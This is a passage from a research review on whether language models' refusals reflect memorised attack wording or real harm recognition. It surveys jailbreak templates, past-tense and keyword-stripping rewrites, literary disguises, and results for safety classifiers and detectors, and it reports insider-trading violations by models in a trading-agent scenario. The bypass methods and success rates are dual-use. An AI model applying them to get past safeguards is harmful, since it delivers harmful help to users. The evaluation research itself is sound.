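When the same attacks are run on several versions of a model, differences in difficulty between old and new attacks can't distort the comparison. A version released before an attack was published shows how well the attack works on a model that hasn't been exposed to it, unless the developer knew about the attack privately. If a version released after publication refuses far more often, the change must come from the system, because the attacks are the same.

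A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that splits attacks by date and compares a chat model's refusals on either side of its own cutoff. The closest experiment is in an older paper, *Do Anything Now*, which ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. It used 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to financial advice, and asked each one five times with each of 55 templates from the 11 largest groups. It also tried 129 templates from smaller groups and asked the questions with no template. The table shows the share of attempts that drew an answer.

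| Version of GPT-3.5 | No template | 55 main templates, average | Most effective main template | 129 other templates, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

All three versions answered the questions about equally often when no template was used, so the model's response to the templates had changed, and it had not simply become more cautious about these topics. When the researchers put a harmless question, such as the result of 1 + 1, into the templates that no longer worked, the November version still refused. They suspect OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts.

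This is strong evidence of cue-based or memorised refusal, because a sum contains nothing harmful to recognise. Random typos in 5 percent of the words raised the average attack success rate from 10.3 to 38.8 percent, which suggests that the safeguard depended partly on the exact text. The rate was still well below the 68.5 percent recorded in March. The safeguard also stopped most of the less popular templates, so it was not limited to a short list of famous strings.

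Ten of the 11 main groups had begun circulating by June 13, yet the June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one. Evidently, OpenAI had not always acted on an attack that was published before a version's release. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated training cutoff was September 2021, before any of these templates appeared. An evaluator who relied on that date would have counted all of them as unseen and concluded that the November version's refusal had generalised.

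More recent comparisons cover more models but have weaker controls. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of better safety training. But they generated the attacks with the help of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini. Attacks fitted to an older model may fail on a newer one even if the newer model has never trained on them and is no safer in general. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) similarly found that four older attacks never succeeded on a set of AdvBench requests with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model may have trained on these attacks, it may be safer in general, or the attacks may fit it poorly.

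General improvement is the hardest of these to remove. Suppose an old version refuses 30 percent of a fixed set of published attacks and a new one refuses 80 percent. If the refusal rate on comparable private attacks also rose, from 30 to 65 percent, exposure can account for only 15 of the 50 points. A clean control model allows the same subtraction in forecasting. The subtraction can also remove part of the effect of exposure, because training on the published attacks may have improved refusals of the private ones.

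Plain requests are an easier control to obtain, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, build their score on them. They send each harmful request once as it stands and again inside several jailbreaks, and define

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack.

Across eight open-weight systems, the average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the larger systems were safer under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may refuse because of the jailbreak's form rather than its content. They also consider other explanations, including robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors by the judge, which tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

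For GPT-3.5, the same subtraction gives a gap of 27.5 points in March and −31.3 points in November. By November, wrapping a question in a known template made an answer much less likely than asking it directly. A negative gap alone does not prove that a model reacts to the template, but the refused sums make that explanation much more convincing for GPT-3.5.

Controlling for plain requests does not rule out all general improvement. A model could get better at recognising harmful requests in any kind of role play, published or not, while handling direct questions as before. Its resilience gap would then shrink just as if it had memorised the templates.

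General safety can also get worse between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on two attack families. The attack success rate was 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on the later Fable 5.1. One family revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, so the models did not all face the same prompts. The other family, based on persuasion, makes a single attempt with no feedback, and the models ranked in the same order on it, at 3.00, 0.42 and 7.63 percent respectively. If a new version had memorised some published attacks but become weaker in general, the two changes could cancel out and leave its refusal rate on a fixed attack set unchanged.

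## What happens when harmful requests are reworded

A paraphrase holdout needs no dates, but the evaluator must make sure only the wording changes. A rewording can make a request vaguer, more complicated or more innocent, and a model might answer it for any of those reasons. Researchers who test models' abilities have studied this problem most carefully.

### Paraphrase tests of ability

A model can memorise a test without seeing its exact text, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword the items of three tests until a search for matching phrases no longer found them. They then fine-tuned small models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice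 exam in 57 subjects, it rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the score almost as much, to 80.9 percent.

The models trained on the reworded MMLU items 16 times, much more often than they would see most test items in pretraining. But safety data often contain many versions of one harmful request, so a model may refuse a paraphrase because it trained on a similar one. Passing a paraphrase test therefore doesn't show that a model recognises harm.

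Writing new problems avoids this weakness but makes it harder to keep the difficulty constant. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 human-written problems designed to match GSM8K. Models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Memorisation and ability coexisted in Phi-2, which scored 6 percent lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

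The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models released before GSM8K existed each did about equally well on both sets. The timed averages each have a margin of error of about one problem, and the two old models were weak at arithmetic. Still, all three checks suggest that the new problems were not much harder.

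*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also varied school arithmetic problems. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), it found that performance varied widely after minor symbolic changes or the addition of irrelevant clauses. An irrelevant clause can distract even a model that has memorised nothing, so a drop in performance after adding one is weak evidence of memorisation.

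### Rewording effects in later studies

The best check on the method comes from models whose training is known. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed results from Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items. They compared each model's accuracy on original and reworded items, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model:

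corrected gap = (original − reworded), tested model − (original − reworded), clean model.

Models trained on the original test items had an average corrected gap of 18.7 percentage points. Two models trained only on the legitimate practice questions had a gap of −1.2 points. Subtracting the clean model's result was essential because rewording could itself make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, it lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points.

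The method failed when the models had trained on the reworded items. Their corrected gap was −9.1 points, so they appeared uncontaminated. Comparing the reworded items with newly written ones revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points. Yang and colleagues had warned about this weakness, and Xiao and Cheng measured it with known controls. They also examined 47 public models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, and found little sign that some had gained much more than others from contamination.

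Later models still lose some accuracy when questions are reworded, but the tests are often small. *Magenta* (2026) reworded every problem in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but kept the quantities and answers the same. Accuracy fell from 90.0 to 86.7 percent for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80 to 70 percent for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B. The contest has 30 problems, so these are net losses of one and three problems. *Magenta* treats stability under rewording as necessary but not sufficient evidence against contamination, and notes that changing the numbers would be a stronger test.

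*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where the study had also found a lot of contamination. This pattern is consistent with memorisation, but indirect references are also harder to follow, and 100 questions across six subjects average only about 17 per subject.

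An average can also hide many changes in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, using settings that removed randomness from replies. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but the result changed on up to 23 percent of questions. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most common result across the paraphrases differed from the original result on 12.7 percent of questions, while accuracy based on the most common answer rose by 1.5 points.

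A single refusal that disappears after rewording is weak evidence of memorisation. Rewording only the requests that a model refused at first also biases the result. If a model refused any wording 80 percent of the time, the selected originals would have a refusal rate of 100 percent and their rewordings 80 percent, a 20-point drop caused entirely by the selection.

Rewording does not always change behaviour much. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse stored facts about a user, for example by bringing them into an unrelated conversation. On 50 samples of that kind, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36 to 34 percent after rewording, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68 to 76 percent. These results do not show that refusals would also be stable under rewording.

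### Changing the tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1 percent of the direct requests and 88 percent of the past-tense ones.

The 88 percent figure is the share of requests answered within 20 attempts, each with a new rewording. The rate for a single attempt was 57 percent, which is a fairer measure of what rewording does to a refusal because extra attempts also give random variation more chances to produce an answer.

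The two figures also show that rewording worked better on some requests than on others. Twelve of the 100 requests failed on all 20 attempts, but if every request had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, all 100 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The rewording was least successful on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that alarming words often remain after the change of tense in these categories, which would fit cue-based refusal.

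A repeat of the experiment put the requests in the future tense. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, with 20 attempts for each reworded version.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
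| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

All eight models have since been superseded. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against optimised attack strings, but this training gave it almost no protection against a change of tense.

The past tense worked better than the future tense on every model. If refusals depended only on exact strings, the two should have worked about equally well, since both change the string. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Treating them that way may be partly reasonable, because a question about how people once did something has more innocent uses than a question about how to do it next week.

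OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, provide some evidence for this. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes included a statement that a past-tense request might be harmful, followed by a decision to answer because it was about history. Since the reasoning had already identified the possible harm, a missing cue cannot explain these answers. The models' input filters blocked an average of 78 percent of the direct requests but only 27 percent of the past-tense ones.

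The measured success rate also depended on the judge. For past-tense requests to GPT-4o, it was 88 percent with the GPT-4 judge, 65 percent with a judge based on Llama-3 70B, and 73 percent with a simple rule-based judge. The Llama judge's instructions required specific harmful details, so some of the answers it rejected may have been ordinary history. Its rate was still far above the 1 percent it gave for direct requests.

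A comparison with an older attack points towards memorisation or patching. Published attack suffixes, optimised on another model, succeeded on 47 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 percent with GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. Past-tense requests, a newer attack, succeeded more often with GPT-4o (65 percent) than with GPT-3.5 Turbo (47 percent). OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on such suffixes, or the suffixes may simply have transferred poorly to it.

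### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested it on the other 50 requests and on 100 borderline but harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
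|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning also protected against requests that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had not merely memorised 394 strings. But it had learned from many past-tense examples, and the test requests used the same tense. The growing number of mistaken refusals suggests that part of the improvement came from the model becoming more likely to refuse in general. The best evidence here that it learned something more selective is the result with 2 percent refusals in the data, where protection improved a lot and mistaken refusals rose only a little.

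The harmless requests were not in the past tense, so the experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned model would also refuse an innocent question about history. Matching each harmful past-tense request with a similar harmless one would have tested this directly.

### Removing alarming words

When Golchin and Wetter removed alarming words from AdvBench, the average attack success rate across their ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent. On HarmBench it rose from 10.55 to 79.10 percent. They had designed the method using those two sets, so they also tried it on StrongREJECT after removing the items taken from AdvBench. The rate there rose from 3.54 to 88.06 percent.

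A good score on the original wording did not predict a good score on the rewrite. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original requests but gave harmful answers to 95.65 percent of the rewritten ones, the highest rate among the ten models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, at 79.71 percent, up from 2.42 percent on the originals.

The scoring was stricter for the rewrites, because an answer to an original request counted if it was unsafe, but an answer to a rewrite also had to be of practical use. GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers, so the researchers compared its judgments with those of three human experts on 100 replies. It matched the experts' majority view on safety 90 percent of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 82 percent of the time. Errors on that scale could change the averages by several points but could not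 produce a rise of about 70 or 80 points.

Many of the rewrites also moved the request into a fictional setting. Testing four versions of each request would separate the effect of the setting from that of vocabulary: the original, one that only replaces alarming words with neutral ones, one that only adds a fictional setting, and one that does both. If neutral words alone caused most of the rise, the case for cue-based refusal would be much stronger. If the fictional setting caused most of it, the result would look more like an ordinary role-play attack.

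### Near-duplicates in the test sets

In the same study, Golchin and Wetter measured how repetitive the test sets are. They converted each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the items on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They treated an item as a duplicate if its similarity to any other item passed a chosen threshold. For comparison, they did the same with samples of the same size from GSM8K.

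At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of AdvBench's items were near-identical to another item, as were more than 11 percent at 0.99. At 0.85, about 11 percent of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16 percent of its items duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5 percent of its GSM8K sample.

The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because arithmetic problems have different characters and stories, while AdvBench consists of one-sentence commands that often open in the same way. But the counts at 0.95 and 0.99 are high even without that comparison.

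A model that refuses one item in a group of near-duplicates will probably refuse the rest, so AdvBench's 520 items provide less evidence than 520 independent requests would. If a researcher splits AdvBench at random into training and test halves, many test items will also have a near-copy in the training half. A high refusal rate on the test half could then come from memorised wording, even though no test string appeared in training. To prevent this, the researcher needs to group the near-duplicates first and put each whole group on one side of the split.

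### Styles, languages and codes

Rewording can also make a model less likely to give harmful help. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, took 440 unsafe instructions and produced 20 variants of each, including slang, misspellings, translations, codes and several kinds of persuasion. They tested the 8,800 variants on eight models. The table gives results for three of the models, as percentage-point changes from the share of original instructions each model carried out.

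| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Llama-3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 30% | 35% | 67% |
| Phrased as a question | +2 | −1 | −13 |
| Misspellings | +5 | +1 | +2 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +16 |
| French | +2 | +8 | +7 |
| Tamil | +1 | +34 | −49 |
| Morse code | −20 | −35 | −65 |
| Appeal to logic | +60 | +43 | +13 |

Misspellings had a small effect, which is evidence against pure string memorisation because a misspelt request is a new string. Persuasion had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B. But persuasion adds an argument for complying, so it is better to treat it as an attack template than as a paraphrase.

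In the experiment on tense, the rewording usually also turned a command into a question, which could have affected refusals by itself. In SORRY-Bench, phrasing instructions as questions changed the rates for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3 8B by no more than 2 points. The question form therefore probably explains little of the much larger past-tense effect on those models.

The drops for Morse code do not necessarily show safer behaviour, because Xie and colleagues count any reply without substantial harmful help as a refusal, and most models produced nonsense when they could not read a code. Mistral 7B's drop in Tamil also came from poor understanding, while newer models with better Tamil often gave more harmful help than they had in English. Testing a harmless request in the same language or code would show whether the model could understand such requests. If it could not, its failure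 to answer the harmful version is not evidence of safety.

### Literary disguises

In a more recent study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models from the leading developers. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and rewrote them as humanities-style exercises, such as interpreting a theological text. The attack success rate was 3.84 percent for the original requests. For the five types of rewrite, it ranged from 36.8 to about 65 percent, with an overall average of about 55 percent.

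Besides changing the wording, these rewrites hide the request's aim and give the model an analytical task to complete. Galisai and colleagues designed them to exploit both failures that Wei and colleagues had described. Because each rewrite puts a known harmful request into a new template, the results are good evidence that refusals fail against these disguises, but weaker evidence that the models had memorised the original requests.

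Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73 percent of the rewritten requests, 14 points more than for the originals, while the rate for Moonshot AI's models rose by 72.5 points. Every model received the same rewritten requests, so their harmful aim must often have remained recognisable, unless Anthropic's models were refusing because the format was strange. Testing the models on harmless exercises in the same format would distinguish between these explanations.

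### When the published wording does worst

If a model has memorised its refusals, it should be safest on the published wording. Libert and Henselmans found the opposite in some models when they tested the insider-trading scenario described earlier, in which the model works as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. The Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* gives the fullest account of their experiment. Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 variants of the prompt, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran every prompt 100 times on each model, and the violation rate is the share of runs in which the model made the illegal trade.

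Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31 percent of runs with the published wording and almost never with the much shorter or much longer variants. Llama 3.3 made it in about 85 percent of runs with the published wording and almost never with the much shorter variants. The account is inconsistent about Llama 3.3 on the much longer variants, reporting near-perfect refusal in one passage and frequent, erratic violations in others.

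*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, an earlier study from the same group by Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), found a similar pattern with 36 smaller changes and 300 runs of each. Four of the seven models made the illegal trade in some runs, and all four did so more often with the published version than on average across the variants. Henselmans and Prinzhorn suggested that the original may contain subtle cues that encourage the trade, or that models may have trained on the published paper and learned to imitate the misconduct it describes. The scenario's creators had included a marker string to request that developers leave the scenario out of training data, but developers can ignore that request.

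Imitation of the paper cannot explain the whole pattern, because Claude Haiku 3 also did worst with wording close to the published version, and its training data should have ended before the scenario appeared in November 2023. Libert and Henselmans suggest that the original happens to have a length and structure that encourage violations. Selection could also produce the pattern. The scenario attracted attention because GPT-4 often misbehaved in it, and a random change to an unusually effective prompt will usually make it less effective.

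Two further results count against the explanation that the models had memorised the exact wording. Qwen 3's violation rate was about as high for variants of similar length as for the original, so the violations occurred across a range of wordings. When Henselmans and Prinzhorn changed only the company's name, Llama 3.3's violation rate ranged from 43.0 to 88.3 percent. The rate with the original name, WhiteStone, was 77.3 percent, so at least one invented name produced a higher rate.

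All of this evidence comes from a single scenario, but it does show that the direction of a gap alone is not enough to tell whether a model has seen a published prompt. The model could have memorised the prompt and become safer on it, memorised it and become less safe, or never seen it and still behave differently because of its wording.

### Checking that a rewording keeps its aim

A rewritten request is useful for a paraphrase holdout only if a full answer to it would also be a full answer to the original. The most systematic method in these studies comes from Faghih and colleagues, who worked with ordinary questions. They first discarded paraphrases that were too similar to the original, using the measure

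overlap = words in common / words in the shorter version,

and kept only those below 0.8. For example, "How do you make the house sauce?" and "Tell me how you make the house sauce" have six words in common, and the shorter has seven. The overlap is 0.86, so the pair fails. "What goes into your sauce, and how is it prepared?" shares only two words with the first question, which gives an overlap of 0.29.

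They then used a language model to check whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model to check entailment in both directions, meaning that each version had to follow from the other. Checking only one direction would let through a paraphrase that had lost or gained a condition. Finally, people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that had passed and judged that 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

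Two prompts can ask for the same facts but suggest different purposes. A harmful request reworded in the past tense, for example, may ask for the same information as the original but sound like a historian's question. A developer could reasonably allow a general answer to the past-tense version and refuse to give detailed instructions in response to the original. Human reviewers therefore need to judge the likely use of the answer as well as its content, preferably without knowing how any model responded.

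Andriushchenko and Flammarion, like Golchin and Wetter, dealt with part of this problem by judging each reply against the original harmful request. A harmless answer to a rewording that had lost the harmful aim should then not count as a success and inflate the attack success rate. But this method does not check whether the rewordings kept that aim, so when a model refuses one that did not, the refusal still counts as evidence of safety.

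A harmful request can be harder to recognise as harmful after rewording, even if its aim stays the same. Xiao and Cheng's correction would apply here, with refusal rates in place of accuracy. Suppose the tested model's refusal rate falls from 95 to 70 percent after rewording, while the rate for a model with no exposure to the originals falls from 85 to 70 percent. The rewording explains about 15 points of the tested model's 25-point drop, and the other 10 may come from exposure. As in forecasting, a poor control would make this estimate unreliable.

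### Measuring distance from the original

The result from a single rewrite depends on how far it departs from the original request, so a series of rewrites, each further from the original, gives more information. The evaluator might begin by changing punctuation and word order, go on to synonyms and new sentence structures, then replace the alarming words, and add a new setting or task only at the end.

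The stage at which the refusal rate drops helps identify the cause. An early drop suggests that the model memorised the string, and a drop when the alarming words disappear suggests that it relied on those words as a cue. A drop that comes only when the rewrite adds a fictional world or an analytical task suggests a successful new attack, and is weak evidence about whether the model had memorised the original.

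Word overlap alone is a poor measure of these steps. Replacing one alarming word may remove the only cue while barely changing the overlap. A translation may keep the cue even though it changes every word. The evaluator therefore needs to record separately whether cues were removed and how much of the text changed.

The Aithos variants come closest to such a series, with length as a rough measure of distance. The series should extend in more than one direction. Qwen 3 refused both much shorter and much longer versions, so a test that used only those would have missed its failures at the original length.

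## Public prompts against private ones

A model can pass a paraphrase test because it trained on similar wordings, so some evaluators write new requests from scratch and keep them private. These new requests may be harder to refuse than the published ones. Two studies report very large gaps between public and private prompts, but in both studies the private prompts differ from the public ones in many ways besides being new.

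### Ten safety classifiers and 145 new prompts

The safety classifiers in Young's study are small models that screen prompts before they reach a chatbot. Young tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop in accuracy, from 91 percent on the public prompts to 34 percent on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent.

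These figures count harmful and harmless prompts together, and the public and new sets contain very different mixes of the two. The rows in the paper's table of sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the table gives the total as 510. A breakdown by attack type elsewhere in the paper implies that the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts.

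The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters most for a permissive classifier. A classifier that approved every prompt would be right only on the harmless ones, so it would score 38 percent (500/1,300) on the public set and 7 percent (10/145) on the new set. Its accuracy would drop by 32 points even though it had memorised nothing.

Young also reports each classifier's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because Young gives no separate scores for the ten new harmless prompts.

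| Classifier | Published drop in accuracy, in points | Harmless prompts allowed | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 92% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 88% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 97% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 66% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

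The mix of prompts explains most or all of the drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, but almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, which is still more than 50 points on harmful prompts alone.

The table gives little support to Young's suggestion that a classifier with a small drop, such as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, may be the better choice against new attacks. That classifier had the smallest drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and failed to approve a third of the harmless ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. On the new prompts, its d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful from harmless, was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, yet its d′ was still 0.8 to 1.0, and the newer Granite's was 1.0 to 1.2. These values count false alarms across all the harmless prompts.

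Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B made some of its errors by answering the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, which happened in about 11 percent of cases. Young gives the model's miss rate as 12.5 percent in one place and about 51 percent in another, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out replies without a verdict.

The public prompts mostly ask for harm openly or use well-known role-play templates, while many of the new ones present a request as part of a security audit or a thesis. Because the payload, template and style all changed at once, the cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is unclear. Young accepts that a change in the kind of prompt could have produced it without any memorisation.

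Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund. Both come from categories in which the scoring counts approval as an error, but many people would want a classifier to approve them. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may have been too strict.

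The results on older attacks also fit poorly with memorisation as the main explanation. On average, the classifiers let through 46 percent of the jailbreaks posted in 2022 and 2023, compared with 8 to 24 percent of the plain requests from JailbreakBench, depending on the category. At least seven of the ten classifiers missed each of 291 prompts. Only 145 of the prompts tested were new, so at least 146 of those 291 were already public.

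Young also found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point across seven versions of the instructions around each prompt, and took this as evidence of real understanding. But the prompts stayed the same, so the accuracy of a classifier that had memorised them would have been just as stable.

### Sixty robotics scenarios against AdvBench

Wedd tested chat models and, unlike Young, used one of them as a control. The public prompts were the first 60 requests in AdvBench, and the private ones were 60 robotics scenarios from six attack families. In one family, each step of a plan looks harmless but the whole plan causes injury or damage. In another, the prompt includes a claim that there is no time to think.

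| Model | AdvBench requests answered | New scenarios answered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 15.3% of 59 | 98.3% of 60 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron-3-nano-30b (control) | 43.3% of 30 | 76.7% of 60 | 33.4 |

Wedd attributes the excess of 83.1 − 33.4 = 49.7 points to contamination. Like any difference-in-differences estimate, this assumes that the control model is uncontaminated and that both models' rates would have risen equally without contamination. If Nemotron had also trained on AdvBench, the true effect on Qwen could be larger.

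The excess is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error with these sample sizes is about 23 points either way. The choice of scale also makes little difference. The excess would be about 55 points if difficulty multiplied both models' odds of answering by the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points.

The assumption of an equal rise is much harder to defend. Wedd's scenarios are longer than AdvBench's requests, and they hide or excuse the harm. Wedd replies that the same differences applied to Nemotron, but they need not have affected both models equally. Qwen3-8b, with 8 billion parameters to Nemotron's 30 billion, may be worse at working out that a series of ordinary crane movements ends with a load falling on someone.

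Keyword scoring is another problem. Wedd counted a reply as compliance unless it contained a recognised refusal phrase, and these labels agreed with a language model's grades only slightly more often than chance (kappa of about 0.1). Wedd argues that the errors cancel because the same method scored both sets of prompts, but this is true only if the errors are equally common in both. They may not be, because a blunt request for malware usually draws a stock refusal, while a model could decline to move a robot without using any of the listed phrases.

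Wedd's own results show how large such errors can be. Qwen3.5, a much larger model, returned a blank reply to 11 of 28 new scenarios, and the keyword method counted every blank as compliance. Counting them as refusals lowers the model's compliance rate from 46.4 to 7.1 percent. That 39-point correction is not far short of the 49.7 points attributed to contamination in Qwen3-8b.

A third model, Trinity Large Preview, answered 36.7 percent of the AdvBench requests. Wedd gives its rate on the new scenarios as 88.1 percent in one table and 56.7 percent in another, without explanation, so the gap between the two prompt sets is either 51 or 20 points. With Trinity as the control instead of Nemotron, Qwen's excess would be about 32 points using the 88.1 percent figure and 63 using the 56.7 percent figure.

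Failure First, the project behind Wedd's paper, had earlier called the evidence for overfitting to AdvBench inconclusive because the new scenarios were also more sophisticated attacks. It also reported the opposite gap for Nemotron, which answered 43.3 percent of the AdvBench requests but none of 15 new prompts from a different private set. Even with only 15 prompts, zero successes would be almost impossible if the true rate were anywhere near the 76.7 percent in Wedd's table. Nemotron's gap evidently depends on which new prompts it receives, so it isn't a general measure of how much novelty matters.

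The two reports also differ on Qwen3-8b's compliance rate on AdvBench, which was 3.3 percent in the earlier report and 15.3 percent in the paper.

Wedd and Failure First both describe a better experiment, which would use new one-line requests that are as direct as AdvBench's but ask for different harmful things. GSM1k did something similar for school arithmetic, with checks that the old and new problems were about equally hard. A drop in refusals on such requests would be much stronger evidence of contamination than the drop on robotics scenarios.

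### A detector that scored 1.000 and 0.000

In a third comparison, a detector did perfectly on the private prompts and failed on the public ones. Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed),

which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing. A detector called protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on their private set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They conclude that it had memorised known attacks and could not generalise to later ones.

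However, the two sets test different tasks. The private set contains jailbreaks, prompt injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions) and harmless prompts. The JailbreakBench set has 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, with no attack templates. A detector that looks for templates can do well on the private set and flag nothing in the JailbreakBench set, without having memorised anything.

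The other results in the study fit this explanation. A second specialised detector, jackhhao-jailbreak, caught only 8 percent of the harmful JailbreakBench requests. Two general-purpose language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, caught 87 and 91 percent. A third specialised detector caught 81 percent but also flagged half of the harmless requests.

The score of 0.000 can't be quite what the paper calls it, the best F1 score over all possible thresholds. With a low enough threshold, a detector flags everything. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that gives

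F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100 + 0) = 0.667.

The zero presumably comes from a fixed threshold. The detector's scores did contain a weak signal, since a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 60 percent of the time.

The private set's prompts may not have been new, because a language model wrote them and, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, may have reproduced attacks already in circulation. They also used the set while developing GuardNet, their own detector. Choosing the best threshold for the 50 prompts raised GuardNet's F1 score on them from 0.77 to 0.92, but it reached only 0.714 on JailbreakBench. Repeated tuning on a private set makes it less of a holdout, even if nobody else sees it.

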